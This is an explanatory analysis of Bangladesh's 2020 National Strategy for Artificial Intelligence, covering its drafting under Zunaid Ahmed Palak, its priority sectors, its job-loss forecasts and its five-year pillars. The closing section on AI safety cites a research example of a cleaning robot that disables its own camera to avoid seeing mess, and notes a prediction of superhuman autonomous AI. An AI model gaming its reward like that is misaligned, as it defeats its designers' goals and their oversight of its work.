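# Zunaid Ahmed Palak and Bangladesh's 2020 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence

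## How the strategy was drafted and presented, 2018 to March 2020

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence is a five-year government plan to bring AI into Bangladesh's economy and public services. The Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Division, which runs the government's digital policy, issued it in March 2020. Zunaid Ahmed Palak headed the division as state minister, a rank below full minister, and spoke for the plan at home and abroad. He belonged to Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's Awami League, which governed Bangladesh from 2009 until August 2024.

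The ICT Division's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is 55 pages long. It names seven priority sectors for AI, including agriculture and health. It also sets out six pillars of work, including research, skills and data, each with a year-by-year roadmap and a list of lead ministries. It presents AI as an "accelerator" for a digitisation drive that had already run for about ten years.

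### Digital Bangladesh, the ICT Division and a2i

That drive was Digital Bangladesh, the Awami League's programme to digitise the state and the economy by 2021. Dettoni interviewed Palak about it some eleven years after it began, in *Minister for ICT hails Bangladesh's approach to Industry 4.0*. Palak said that Hasina had announced the vision at the end of 2008 with four aims: developing people's skills, connecting everyone to the internet, moving government online and promoting the domestic ICT industry. He said the government had 16 websites at the start and 46,000 by the time they spoke, all under one portal.

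The ICT Division is part of the Ministry of Posts, Telecommunications and Information Technology, although the AI strategy's roadmaps list the ministry and the division as separate lead bodies. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives Palak's title as State Minister for Information and Communication Technology. His brief therefore covered the whole digital programme, and AI was a late and fairly small addition to it.

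A government programme called a2i, which first stood for Access to Information and later for Aspire to Innovate, did much of the practical work of Digital Bangladesh. UNDP's *Access to Information (a2i-II) Programme Final Project Review Report* (2019) dates its start to 2007, when it aimed to make public services more transparent and less wasteful. By the end of 2019 it had set up 5,865 digital centres, where private entrepreneurs working from government premises help people with tasks such as birth registration and land records. It also built the national web portal and an electronic filing system for government offices. a2i belonged to the Prime Minister's Office for its first eleven years, until the government moved it to the ICT Division, which Palak oversaw, on 1 July 2018.

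UNDP was a partner in a2i and its report is mostly praise, which makes the problems it describes more believable. Only 61% of citizens were satisfied with the service points, against a target of 80%. Officials had improved how they collected data, but decisions based on that data had "yet to take root within the government". Many of the civil servants' innovations lapsed when the person behind them was transferred or retired. An AI strategy that relied on government data would face the same problems.

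### From eight pillars to six

A director of a2i later said work on the strategy began in 2018. Many governments were writing AI plans at the time. The strategy's annex covers 28 countries and territories, and most of the plans and announcements in it date from 2017 and 2018, including neighbouring India's, from June 2018.

The earliest publicly documented version is an outline from the spring of 2019. GISWatch's *Artificial intelligence and labour rights in the ready-made garments sector in Bangladesh* (2019), a chapter in a civil-society report on AI and human rights, describes it and cites a post that Shofiul Alam published on Medium on 12 April 2019. The next surviving version is the ICT Division's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of Bangladesh*, a full-length text headed "Draft version 3:0" on each page. It is undated but uses exchange rates from June 2019, so the drafters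 probably finished it in mid-2019 or later.

| | Outline (by April 2019) | Draft version 3.0 (probably mid-2019 or later) | March 2020 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillars | Eight | Six | Six |
| Sectors | Eight | Seven listed, but "8" in one passage | Seven listed, but "8" in one passage |
| Period | 2020 to 2025 | 2019–20 to 2023–24 | 2020–21 to 2024–25, except the data pillar, which ends in 2023–24 |

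Most of the restructuring happened between the outline and draft version 3.0. Six of the eight pillars carried over under the same or similar names. The drafters dropped "AI in the government" and "inclusive and diverse AI". Dropping the first mattered little because the outline already listed citizen services as a sector, and later versions kept public service delivery on that list. Inclusion was not similarly covered elsewhere. The later texts list "fairness" as one topic for future ethics guidelines and use "inclusive" as one of several adjectives for what AI ethics should be, but they devote no pillar to either.

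Some of the surviving pillars changed in scope. The funding pillar narrowed from the "AI ecosystem" to AI start-ups. The pillar on ethics, privacy and security expanded to include "regulations", and the one on "skilling" expanded to include "re-skilling". Draft version 3.0 also has a section on job losses, a subject that GISWatch had criticised the outline for leaving out.

Environment, water and renewable energy were dropped from the sector list. The published strategy's executive summary refers to seven national priority sectors, but the chapter on sectors opens with "8 national priority sectors" and then lists seven. Draft version 3.0 has the same mismatch. Somebody probably deleted the eighth sector and forgot to change the number, though no drafter has confirmed this.

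### What changed before publication

The strategy changed very little between draft version 3.0 and March 2020. The chapters, pillars, steps under each pillar and lead ministries stayed essentially the same. Each of the seven sector lists gained one or two items, such as smart public transport or insurance products tailored to the customer. The health list gained national forecasting of epidemics. COVID-19 may have prompted that addition, given the month of publication, but the strategy does not mention the disease.

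The drafters' main change was to delay the roadmaps by a year, so that work due to begin in 2019–20 would begin in 2020–21. The paired years match Bangladesh's fiscal year, which runs from July to June, and a plan published in March 2020 could hardly have started in July 2019. Since the steps themselves stayed the same, the first year seems to have passed while the text was still a draft. The data pillar's roadmap contains an error: its last step covers two years, 2022 to 2024, in draft version 3.0 but only 2023–24 in the published text, so the pillar stops a year before the other five. The strategy gives no reason, but a slip in renumbering would account for it.

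GISWatch gives the outline's period as 2020 to 2025, which does not fit a simple one-year delay. Either the drafters brought the start forward to 2019 and then pushed it back, or the outline used less exact dates than the later roadmaps.

Sources disagree on the strategy's date, mostly because there are two full versions. Digital Watch's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* gives March 2020, the date on the cover of the published text. The Commonwealth's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a policy database, gives 2019. Asia News Network's *AI in Bangladesh's public policy* labels the strategy "2019-2024", the span of the roadmaps in draft version 3.0. That draft is on the website of the Bangladesh Computer Council, a government ICT agency, where readers could easily mistake it for the final strategy. Wasif (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, describes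 the strategy as drafted in 2019–2020.

Nobody seems to have edited the text closely before it came out. The pillar on data still promises 5G "by next 2020", which only makes sense if written in 2019, while other passages give 2023. The text also contains the misspelling "rulling government".

Some passages also look borrowed. The chapter on sectors refers to "this AI, R&D Strategic Plan", which is very close to the name of the 2016 American plan in the annex but is not the name of the Bangladeshi document. According to the conclusion, the strategy describes "the connection between AI and diplomacy", but no chapter deals with diplomacy. In the opening sentence, AI performs "psychological errands" such as "basic leadership", where one would expect cognitive tasks and decision-making. Replacing the words of an existing text with synonyms produces this kind of error. All of these passages were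 already in draft version 3.0, so the division had months to catch them.

### Palak in New Delhi

Palak's clearest statement on the strategy before its publication came in October 2019 at the India Economic Summit, a World Economic Forum event in New Delhi. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, he said that AI could do a great deal for humanity and that the ICT Division had prepared a preliminary draft of a national strategy. He added that ICT was already compulsory from school to college, that AI would enter the curriculum soon, and that new curricula were on the way to prepare students for the "fourth industrial revolution" (a common label for the spread of AI, robotics and connected devices).

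The World Economic Forum's head of AI moderated Palak's panel, and the managing director of Hewlett Packard Enterprise in India also spoke. *Positive impacts of AI* (2019), an editorial in The Independent (Bangladesh) on 6 October, dates Palak's remarks on AI to the previous Friday, 4 October, the day Hasina also addressed the summit. It reports that he urged those involved to use AI to raise people's living standards. The editorial calls the planned strategy "commendable and timely" and says it will need a joint effort by everyone concerned to succeed.

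The "preliminary draft" is hard to match to a surviving text. Draft version 3.0 may already have existed by then, but "preliminary" is an odd word for a third version. Palak may have been speaking loosely, or version 3.0 may have come later in the autumn.

The promise about the curriculum is easier to check because the division set a date for it. Draft version 3.0 schedules the step "Introduce AI in Curriculum" for 2021–22. The published strategy schedules it for 2022–23, three years after the summit and later than the promised "soon" suggests.

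### Approval and authorship

It is unclear whether anyone above the ICT Division approved the strategy. The published text has no foreword or note of approval. Basic web searches in English and Bangla turn up no record of a launch event, public consultation or cabinet decision up to March 2020, though newspaper archives may well contain one.

Later sources describe the strategy's status differently. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide for lawyers, mentions only that Bangladesh "has set out" seven priority sectors in it, which doesn't show whether the strategy was approved. Asia News Network reports that Bangladesh adopted the strategy, which suggests a decision by the government as a whole, but no evidence of such a decision has surfaced. Digital Watch uses the safer word "formulated". Bangladesh Computer Council (2023) lists the strategy alongside others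 on robotics, blockchain and the Internet of Things, so it was still in official circulation three years later, but the listing does not prove cabinet approval.

The division consulted outsiders on at least one similar document. On 23 March 2020, the state news agency BSS (2020) reported that the division was preparing a national robotics strategy and that a Bangladesh Computer Council project would hold a series of workshops to gather recommendations. One had taken place the week before, with a chamber of commerce and the employers' federation. The AI strategy may have gone through the same process, but the robotics workshops are not proof that it did.

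CLDP's *Bangladesh*, a notice on a US Department of Commerce website, describes another possible consultation, an online discussion of the AI strategy with 13 Bangladeshi officials and non-officials. According to the notice, speakers from the State Department and the Brookings Institution explained how governments approach AI. The notice gives the date as 10 March but omits the year, so the discussion could have shaped the final text or taken place well after it was finished.

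The main text of the strategy never names Palak. It instead quotes Hasina's declaration that 5G would be running by 2023 and that AI, robotics and other new technologies would become widespread, and calls this declaration "the seed for this AI strategy paper". Palak was politically responsible for the division that produced the strategy, and he told an international audience in New Delhi that it was coming. No evidence shows that he wrote any of it or chose its priorities.

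The strategy does not name a2i either, but a2i's influence is easier to see. The first chapter describes the achievements of Digital Bangladesh, including the digital centres, the national portal, the electronic filing system and the ekSheba service platform. UNDP describes all of these as a2i projects, along with the farmers' website and telephone hotline in the chapter on agriculture. Some of the numbers were old by the time of publication. The strategy credits the digital centres with 422 million services, while UNDP gives 456 million for 2018 and 503 million for 2019. Whoever wrote those pages was probably working from an early set of a2i's own material.

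## The seven priority sectors and the argument about jobs

The strategy explains its choice of priority sectors in a single sentence, citing contribution to GDP and people's basic needs. It gives no scores and no list of rejected sectors. More sectors would follow "step by step" under the formula "AI + X (Anything)", which could cover almost any sector.

The GDP figures support the choice of sectors less well than they seem to. Bangladesh's ICT Division gives shares of 56.5% for services, 29.2% for manufacturing and 14.2% for agriculture. These add up to 99.9%, so they must cover the whole economy. The services figure appears in the pages on public service delivery, but it must also include shops, banks and every other service business. "Manufacturing" must similarly include the rest of industry, such as construction. The other four sectors have no GDP figure, so the argument for them depends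 on basic needs. That argument is easy to accept for health and education but harder to accept for finance.

For most sectors, the strategy gives about a page of background, then a list of uses for AI and a list of recommendations. The table gives examples.

| Sector | Proposed uses of AI | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Public service delivery | A national digital assistant for information and services; AI-based recruitment | Work with academics to evaluate the effect on services |
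| Manufacturing | Predicting when machines need maintenance; automated quality control | Reform policy to encourage local machine-building |
| Agriculture | Identifying crop diseases from pictures; advice on when to sow | Reduce the number of middlemen between small farmers and buyers |
| Smart mobility and transport | Reducing congestion; analysing drivers' behaviour before issuing licences | Start a citywide road safety programme |
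| Skill and education | Lessons that adapt to each student; interactive tutoring | Add AI to secondary and higher secondary curricula |
| Finance and trade | Fraud detection; credit decisions | Centralise the identity checks that banks run on customers |
| Health | Predicting disease from health records; forecasting epidemics | Set up a central health registry |

The lists are uneven. Fraud detection and predictive maintenance were established uses of machine learning by 2020, and a bank or factory could have started on them without waiting for the government. One transport recommendation consists only of the words "Establish Policy". "Paperless Office" isn't AI, and according to the strategy's first chapter, 5,000 offices were already using electronic filing.

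Some of the proposals also carry risks. Software would help decide who gets a government job, a loan or a driving licence, and the transport proposals include tracking crime data in real time. A later chapter calls for a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the pages on these sectors don't apply it to any of the listed uses.

### Health, from the problem to the recommendations

Health has one of the more detailed entries. The strategy describes a system short of staff and money, with 3.05 physicians and 1.07 nurses per 10,000 people, according to estimates dating back to 2011. Patients pay about 60% of the cost of care themselves. Diabetes, heart disease, hypertension and liver disease are common, and the strategy predicts that Bangladesh will have the world's seventh-largest diabetic population by 2030.

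The strategy then lists about ten uses for AI in health care. Some would make better use of doctors' time, for example by managing appointments and queues, matching patients to the right doctor and handling referrals. Others would help doctors with diagnosis or give patients a virtual assistant. Wearable devices would detect disease early, and portable and virtual care would reach people far from a clinic.

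The first recommendation is the central registry. The others are a risk-based approach to safety, effectiveness and fairness; systems designed around how clinics actually work; affordable tools; a balance between human care and automation; and training. This list is the most careful in the chapter and the only one that sets out safety standards for AI itself.

Several of the uses suit the shortage of staff. A tool that helps a nurse spot a dangerous case could help a great deal where there are so few doctors. But better queues only share out the doctors the country already has, and nothing on the list would clearly reduce the 60% that patients pay. The uses that rely on health records face a more basic problem, because the strategy's own chapter on challenges says that ministries' administrative data are not online and that some may not exist in digital form. The registry would help, but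 the roadmap for the data pillar doesn't include it.

The health entry also lacks an owner, a budget and a measure of success. No roadmap names the health or agriculture ministry as a lead or a stakeholder. At most, they fall under phrases like "respective ministries". The health plan has no target for patients reached, diagnoses improved or clinics connected, so a reader in 2025 could not have used the text to judge whether it had worked. The National Strategy also calls for precision farming to "close yield gaps" but names no crop or yield.

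The strategy leaves most of this to its sixth pillar, on industrialisation. Under that pillar's roadmap, officials develop sector strategies in 2020–21, agree sector roadmaps and budgets in 2021–22, test prototypes in 2022–23 and roll them out on a large scale in 2023–24, with an assessment of social and economic progress in the last year. The planning ministry leads the first two steps and the ICT Division the rest. The order is reasonable, but in the first step officials also have to "select priority areas", which the strategy had supposedly just done, so the seven sectors were closer to a shortlist than a set of plans.

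### The 45% figure

The economic case relies on forecasts by consultancies, the most prominent from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The web summary of PwC's *Sizing the prize* attributes 45% of the total economic gains from AI by 2030 to "product enhancements, stimulating consumer demand". The strategy changes this to "stirring customer demand and product modification", swapping in synonyms as it does elsewhere, but the meaning is the same and the figure is correct here.

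A few pages later, the strategy cites the International Monetary Fund for Bangladesh's growth of 7.1% and adds, in the same sentence, that AI "could boost 45% of gain". Neither PwC nor the IMF made such a forecast for Bangladesh. The strategy presents PwC's 45%, which is a share of the worldwide gain from AI, as the size of the gain. If AI adds $100 to world output over the period, about $45 comes from better products and the demand they create, and about $55 from higher labour productivity. The percentage would be the same even if the total gain were tiny.

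PwC's full report estimates that world GDP could be up to 14% higher in 2030 because of AI, with gains of 26.1% for China and 14.5% for North America. It gives no separate figure for Bangladesh, which presumably falls under "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets". The estimate for that group is only 5.6%, because PwC expected developing countries to adopt AI much more slowly. A reader who takes the strategy to mean a 45% rise in GDP would therefore expect about eight times the gain that its source supports. PwC also warned that its results were not forecasts of growth, since they compare a world with AI to a baseline without it and leave out financial crises, trade disputes and other shocks.

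The drafters may have meant only that 45% of whatever Bangladesh gains will come from products and demand. That would still apply a worldwide average to a country with very different consumers and industries, and it would not show how much AI is worth to Bangladesh.

Other parts of the case are weak too. A forecast that AI could double growth rates comes from Accenture, another consultancy, and covers 12 developed economies. The strategy also says that unnamed "global research firms" expect Bangladesh's economy to double within ten years. That requires growth of about 7.1% a year, and the strategy reports 8.13% for 2018–19, so the doubling would need no contribution from AI if growth continued at that rate.

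### 75 million jobs lost, 133 million created

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence says that heavily populated countries with mostly low-level skills "might find it difficult to survive" as AI replaces human skills. In response, it cites a global forecast that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and proposes retraining workers and building machinery in Bangladesh.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2018* forecast that 75 million jobs would disappear by 2022 and 133 million new ones would appear. The Forum surveyed companies with more than 15 million workers in total, whose answers implied a loss of 0.98 million jobs and a gain of 1.74 million. It then scaled these numbers up to all large firms worldwide outside agriculture. The Forum called the result "one set of estimates" and advised caution, partly because the estimates covered only a subset of employment.

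The strategy includes none of that caution, and the subset covered by the forecast is a poor match for Bangladesh. According to the strategy's drafters, more than three-quarters of the rural population live off agriculture, which the forecast leaves out. The World Economic Forum has since kept similar limits, excluding small enterprises and the informal sector from the scope of its 2025 survey.

The strategy supports the forecast with a diagram from PwC, which also appears in an article by the firm's chief economist, Hawksworth (2018), *Is Artificial Intelligence Replacing Jobs?* The strategy's caption still refers to "our detailed modeling", although the modelling was PwC's. The diagram shows two effects. The displacement effect occurs when machines become cheaper than people and take over some of their work. The income effect follows when firms use the savings to cut prices, customers can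 afford to buy more, and firms hire workers to meet the extra demand.

Hawksworth applied this to the UK and China. He estimated that in the UK AI would displace about 7 million jobs and create a similar number. In China he expected it to displace around 26% of jobs, but growth in services and construction to more than make up for the losses in farming. He had no estimate for Bangladesh, where the income effect may be weaker. When a garment factory near Dhaka cuts its prices, most of the benefit goes to foreign buyers, who will spend the savings in their own countries. Bangladesh would gain jobs if lower prices brought in enough new orders, but the strategy doesn't discuss this.

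The World Economic Forum's forecast was too high. In 2018 it expected machines' share of working hours spent on tasks to rise from 29% that year to 42% in 2022, and its press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), forecast more than half by 2025. Companies told the Forum for *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* that machines did only 34% of their tasks and that they expected this share to reach 42% in 2027, five years later than the Forum had forecast.

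The job totals are harder to check because the later reports mostly give employers' new expectations rather than the outcomes of the old ones. In 2023 employers expected 69 million new jobs and 83 million lost by 2027, a net loss of 14 million. By January 2025, the Forum was projecting 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost by 2030 (Scoop, 2025). The samples and methods differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. But a net forecast that went from positive to negative and back within seven years was a weak basis for reassuring Bangladeshi workers.

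### Building machines at home

The third answer is the most specific to Bangladesh. Factories there combine cheap local labour with imported machinery, on which the import duty is only 1%. The strategy calls this rate "very harmful" because it removes any incentive to design machines in Bangladesh. It predicts that local engineers would produce cheaper equipment than the world market does, so factories could expand faster and hire the workers displaced by automation.

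Hawksworth's article offers some support. He expected industrial employment in China to hold steady despite automation, partly because China would make the robots and drones. In December 2018 Mahboob Zaman, who ran the software company DataSoft, similarly said that Bangladesh would benefit if it made machines as well as using them, according to The Daily Star's *Automation to cut 53.8 lakh jobs by 2041*.

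Bangladesh would need a competitive machine industry before factories could buy machines locally, and a higher duty in the meantime would raise costs for the exporters who employ the most vulnerable workers. Cheaper machines could also speed up the automation that the drafters want to offset. They don't propose a new rate, estimate how many jobs machine-building would create or include the duty in any of the roadmaps.

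### The garment workers

The same newspaper article reported a more relevant estimate than the Forum's. a2i and the International Labour Organization (ILO) had studied five Bangladeshi industries and found 5.38 million jobs at risk by 2041. Garments accounted for 2.7 million of them, or about 60% of the industry's 4.4 million workers. Furniture came next with 1.38 million. Anir Chowdhury, a2i's policy adviser, called the figures conservative and said job loss would be "our biggest challenge".

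GISWatch used this estimate, with 2040 as the end date, when it criticised the 2019 outline of the strategy. It said the outline ignored job losses altogether, including how and when displaced workers would get compensation, training or new work. Its main concern was women, who do much of the repetitive work in garment factories.

The March 2020 text addresses job losses in a short section on inequality and unemployment. It accepts that "low-end workers" in manufacturing may lose their jobs to automation and that the government will have to think about where they go. It suggests apprenticeships, free or subsidised training, and small loans to help displaced workers start businesses.

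These ideas are sensible, but they take up only one sentence. None of the roadmaps schedules the apprenticeships or loans, and none reserves training for people who have lost their jobs. The section doesn't mention women or compensation. The strategy's general target of training 50,000 people in new technologies would cover less than 2% of the garment jobs at risk, even if every place went to a garment worker.

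GISWatch's account of the factories suggests that the plan would have needed much more. In one study it cites, 72.7% of garment workers had no signed contract. The law entitles laid-off workers to half their basic wage plus allowances only if they are on the employer's master roll and have a year's continuous service. In another study, only 5% of respondents said their factory had training facilities for employees, so apprenticeships would have required new places to train and somebody to pay for them.

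The strategy's strangest omission is the a2i estimate. a2i was already part of the ICT Division when its researchers finished the study in December 2018, according to The Daily Star's *53.8 lakh jobs will be at stake*, which covered the study's unveiling in 2019. The division had a Bangladeshi estimate from its own programme more than a year before it published the strategy, but it used the Forum's global forecast instead. The strategy's only direct reference to the garment industry describes a sector already performing well. The drafters may have thought the study too uncertain or too alarming, but they don't explain the omission. At the unveiling, an official from the Prime Minister's Office said it would be "misleading" to say that people would lose their jobs after automation.

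There were good reasons not to treat the 60% figure as a prediction of unemployment. The Business Standard's *Automation to replace 60% RMG jobs by 2041* reported that a2i's presentation at another seminar forecast that 60% of garment jobs would be automated but nearly two in five workers would end up jobless. In a workforce of 4.4 million, that is about 1.7 million people, a million fewer than the headline figure. Factory owners also disputed the threat. Islam (2019), in *'RMG automation won't reduce scope for manual labour'*, reported that computers did 95% of knitting and that no worker had been dismissed as a result.

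Later evidence points to fewer job losses than a2i estimated, but it doesn't support the owners' position. The Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies estimated that a 50% increase in the use of technology could eliminate a million garment jobs and 1.8 million across industry, Bangladesh Pratidin (2025) reported. Just Style described a study that found labour per production line had fallen by 37% in sweater factories and 27% in woven garment factories. Total employment may not have fallen by as much, since a factory can add lines, but the study does show machines replacing people.

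Bhattacharya, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Is Bangladesh Ready for the Future of Work?* that up to 1.22 million garment jobs were under threat. They also found that retraining routes for displaced workers were still "largely absent" six years after the strategy suggested them.

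## The five-year plans for research, skills, data, law and start-ups

Most of the strategy's commitments, including retraining for displaced workers, depend on its six pillars. Each pillar has a short introduction, a list of aims and a roadmap that names the participants and a lead body for every step. The data pillar has four yearly steps and the others have five, making 29 in all. Palak's ICT Division gave itself the lead on 16 of them and its parent ministry the lead on three. The labour and planning ministries, over which Palak had no authority, lead three each. The ministries of education, finance and science are among the participants but lead none.

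The pillars seem to come from a survey of other governments' AI strategies. In *Building an AI World*, written for the Canadian research institute CIFAR, Dutton (2018) sorted 18 national and regional strategies into eight policy areas. Two of these, "data and digital infrastructure" and "industrialization of AI technologies", are also the names of Bangladeshi pillars. The 2019 outline had eight pillars, and the two that the drafters later dropped, on government and inclusion, also match areas on Dutton's list. The Bangladeshi conclusion even opens like Dutton's, with an "ongoing whirlwind" of AI strategies in place of his "recent flurry".

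Dutton designed his categories to describe strategies, not to plan one. Only five of the 18 strategies addressed all eight areas, and seven addressed four or fewer. Canada, for example, concentrated on research and talent. Bangladesh had less money than most of these countries and so had more reason to focus on a few areas, but its strategy doesn't rank its pillars.

### Research

| Year | Actions | Lead |
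|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Write a national AI research strategy | ICT Division |
| 2021–22 | Set up a National AI Research Center, a centre of excellence and research centres at universities; develop an AI "sandbox" for industry and academia | Ministry of Posts, Telecommunications and Information Technology |
| 2022–23 | Choose priority research areas and raise funds for them; offer scholarships; work with industry; commercialise research | ICT Division |
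| 2023–24 | Form partnerships with foreign research centres; raise international funds; attract Bangladeshi researchers living abroad | National AI Task Force |
| 2024–25 | Establish an AI innovation hub, with an open research platform, shared infrastructure and a knowledge centre | Ministry of Posts, Telecommunications and Information Technology |

The research center is due to open too early in the roadmap, in 2021–22, a year before anyone chooses the research areas or raises money for them. The pillar's list of aims has a more sensible order: collect ideas, choose research areas, allocate a budget and then set up the center. Under the roadmap, the center's managers would have had to hire staff and buy equipment without knowing which areas it would research. The areas could have been chosen in the 2020–21 research strategy, but then the later step of choosing them would be redundant.

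The pillar includes no specific research subjects, not even language technology for Bangla, which Bangladesh had an obvious interest in developing. It gives no location, size or staffing for the centre, and no account of how its work would differ from that of the centre of excellence due in the same year. Some of the plans in Dutton's survey were much more specific. South Korea's provided for five new research centres and six graduate programmes to train 5,000 AI specialists, and Canada's provided for three research institutes.

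The National AI Task Force is also poorly defined. "Build AI Task Force" is the first item in the summary roadmap at the front of the strategy, under 2020. (A commentary in The Daily Star gives 2019 because its author used the earlier draft.) But none of the six pillar roadmaps includes a step to create it, and the strategy doesn't specify its members, its chair or what it could order ministries to do. The task force leads only one of the 29 steps, the research partnerships of 2023–24, and takes part in one other, the innovation hub.

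The plan relied on so many ministries that it needed a body to coordinate them, and the task force was the obvious candidate. Bangladesh planned to set it up after the strategy was finished, so its members would have had to follow a timetable they hadn't helped write. Other governments had used task forces earlier in the process. According to the strategy's annex, Kenya formed an 11-person task force in February 2018 to develop its AI and blockchain strategy.

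### Skills

| Year | Actions | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Write a national strategy for skilling and re-skilling the AI workforce | ICT Division |
| 2021–22 | Set up a National AI Training Institute; train promising people; find suitable posts for existing staff; arrange training for jobs abroad | Ministry of Labour and Employment |
| 2022–23 | Run a national skills programme and a "grassroots talent hunt"; bring in experts; introduce AI into the curriculum | ICT Division |
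| 2023–24 | Establish a local AI marketplace; update the curriculum to match market demand | Ministry of Labour and Employment |
| 2024–25 | Establish an open AI marketplace; support outsourcing and exports of AI products; extend opportunities for jobs abroad | Ministry of Labour and Employment |

This roadmap assigns the curriculum step, which Palak had promised in New Delhi, to the wrong participants. The ICT Division leads it with the industries and labour ministries, but without the education ministry, which appears in the roadmap only in 2020–21, when officials are to write the skills strategy. No step covers training teachers, although the strategy's pages on education recommend it. The labour ministry is to lead a revision of the curriculum a year after AI is added, before most pupils could have finished a course.

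The pillar also conflicts with the research pillar. In 2023–24 the task force would offer "special schemes" to bring Bangladeshi researchers home, and in 2024–25 the labour ministry would help newly trained workers find jobs abroad. A government can reasonably want both, since workers abroad send money home and the country may not have enough AI jobs for everyone it trains. But the strategy doesn't discuss which people the government most wants to keep, which it would have to decide to pursue both.

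The pillar's only numerical target is a government plan to train an initial 50,000 people in emerging technologies within five years. It appears in the introduction and not in the roadmap, so it isn't divided into yearly quotas. The strategy counts 62.4 million people in work, so the target would reach about one worker in 1,250. It also covers blockchain and the Internet of Things, so some of those people would train in fields other than AI.

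Training 50,000 specialists would be very ambitious. That is ten times South Korea's 5,000, and about 70% of the 70,000 people who, according to the strategy, work in Bangladesh's entire software and IT services industry. Short courses would be easier to provide, and elsewhere the strategy suggests three or six months of practical training for government staff. But the strategy also presents skilling and re-skilling as the only way to deal with job losses, and 50,000 places is far too few for that.

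The strategy's total for the workforce is about right, but its split between men and women is badly wrong. The Financial Express' *Economy fosters job rich growth* cites an official survey in which 17.9 million employed young people made up 29.5% of all workers, which implies a total of about 60.7 million. CEIC's *Bangladesh Labour Force Survey*, which republishes the statistics bureau's figures, puts the number of employed women at 18.6 million in 2017. That is more than twice the strategy's 8.3 million, which is closer to the 7.9 million recorded for 2000. A retraining plan that leaves out ten million working women is likely to serve them badly, and women do much of the garment work most exposed to automation.

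### Data and infrastructure

The data pillar's steps are in a better order. Officials define a strategy in 2020–21, build infrastructure in 2021–22, set data standards in 2022–23 and provide AI services and a national dashboard for policymakers in 2023–24. The infrastructure includes a shared national cloud and high-performance computers, which researchers and start-ups would need.

The roadmap adds to the confusion over 5G. It schedules a "Countrywide 5G Network" for 2021–22, under the telecommunications regulator, but other passages give the launch date as 2020 or 2023. If 2023 is right, 5G would have to cover the whole country at least six months before its launch. Bangladesh's ICT Division had a chance to notice this when it moved the roadmap's steps back a year, since draft version 3.0 had scheduled the network for 2020–21. Many of the proposed uses, such as identifying a crop disease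 from a photograph, don't need 5G, so the confusion matters less than it might seem.

The strategy's inconsistent account of the country's data and infrastructure is a bigger problem. The pillar's introduction presents government datasets as already open, but the chapter on challenges describes the lack of open data as a major obstacle. The strategy also lists a top-grade "Tier-IV" data centre among Bangladesh's existing investments, then schedules a "4-Tier Data Center" for 2021–22. Readers cannot tell from the strategy how much of the infrastructure already existed.

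### Ethics and law

The pillar on ethics, privacy, security and regulation starts with a data-sharing policy, a law on data ethics and privacy, and a policy on AI security, all due in 2020–21. The strategy gives only their titles. It doesn't specify whether people would have to consent to the use of their data, who would enforce the law or what the penalties would be. Since a privacy law would restrict the sharing that a data-sharing policy is meant to make easier, the drafters of the two would have had to agree on how much sharing to allow.

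The Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics leads this step, with the law ministry as a participant. The bureau is an odd choice to lead the writing of a privacy law, though it knows about data. In 2021–22 the ICT Division would hold seminars and run awareness campaigns. The law ministry would publish and enforce the new rules in 2022–23, and guidelines for algorithms would follow in 2023–24. The ICT Division would form a legal committee and start "monitoring & regulation" only in 2024–25, when the laws would have been in force for about two years, although the committee would have been more useful at the start.

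The pillar's most specific protection is the right to an explanation. In its chapter on challenges, the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence says it can be very hard to know why an algorithm reached a decision, and that no clear rules determine who is responsible when an algorithm causes harm. It recommends the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a model and calls for a right to an explanation in "each and every process". With that right, a farmer refused a loan by a bank's software could ask which facts had counted against her.

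The roadmap turns this right into a guideline. A guideline may help a bank that wants to explain its decisions, but the farmer couldn't enforce it against a bank that refuses. The guideline would also come too late to shape the first systems. Under the industrialisation pillar, ministries would test prototypes in 2022–23 and start using them on a large scale in 2023–24, the year officials were to write the guideline. Adding explanations to a system after it has been designed can be difficult or impossible, depending on the type of model.

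Chambers and Partners describe a broader planned framework, with rules on certification, data retention and intellectual property, but none of these appears in the pillar's aims or roadmap. The aims include ethics guidelines on "fairness, safety, cyber security, and transparency", but the roadmap has no separate step for writing them. They may fall under the "Guideline For AI Algorithm" of 2023–24.

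### AI safety and machines that surpass humans

The strategy deals with AI safety in one sentence, which describes it as the effort to avoid accidents and "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design. The sentence closely follows the abstract of a well-known research paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined accidents with the same four words and also traced them to the poor design of "real-world" systems. The strategy uses "genuine" in place of "real-world".

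The definition is good, and the paper shows how a government could have used it. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by cause. Designers may give a system the wrong goal, so that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own camera. They may choose the right goal but lack the time or money to check the system's work often enough. Or the system may learn from poor or insufficient data and then fail in unfamiliar conditions.

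The last of these was a practical concern for Bangladesh, which was likely to import much of its AI. A diagnostic tool trained on patients in Europe or America might make more mistakes on patients in Dhaka, and its users might not notice. Officials could have required local tests before a hospital bought such a tool, or a system for reporting failures afterwards, but the strategy schedules neither. Its closest measures are the AI security policy, which may concern only cyberattacks, and the algorithm guideline.

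The passage on machines surpassing humans is about as short. It comes in the first chapter, which divides AI into "narrow", "general" and "super". Under "super", the strategy says that AI may become "intellectually superior to humans in every way" in the near future, and that robots may become aware and work without people, perhaps under the direction of another AI. This is a remarkable prediction for a government to publish, but it serves as a definition and the strategy never returns to it. None of the 29 steps deals with controlling such systems, monitoring progress towards them or cooperating internationally.

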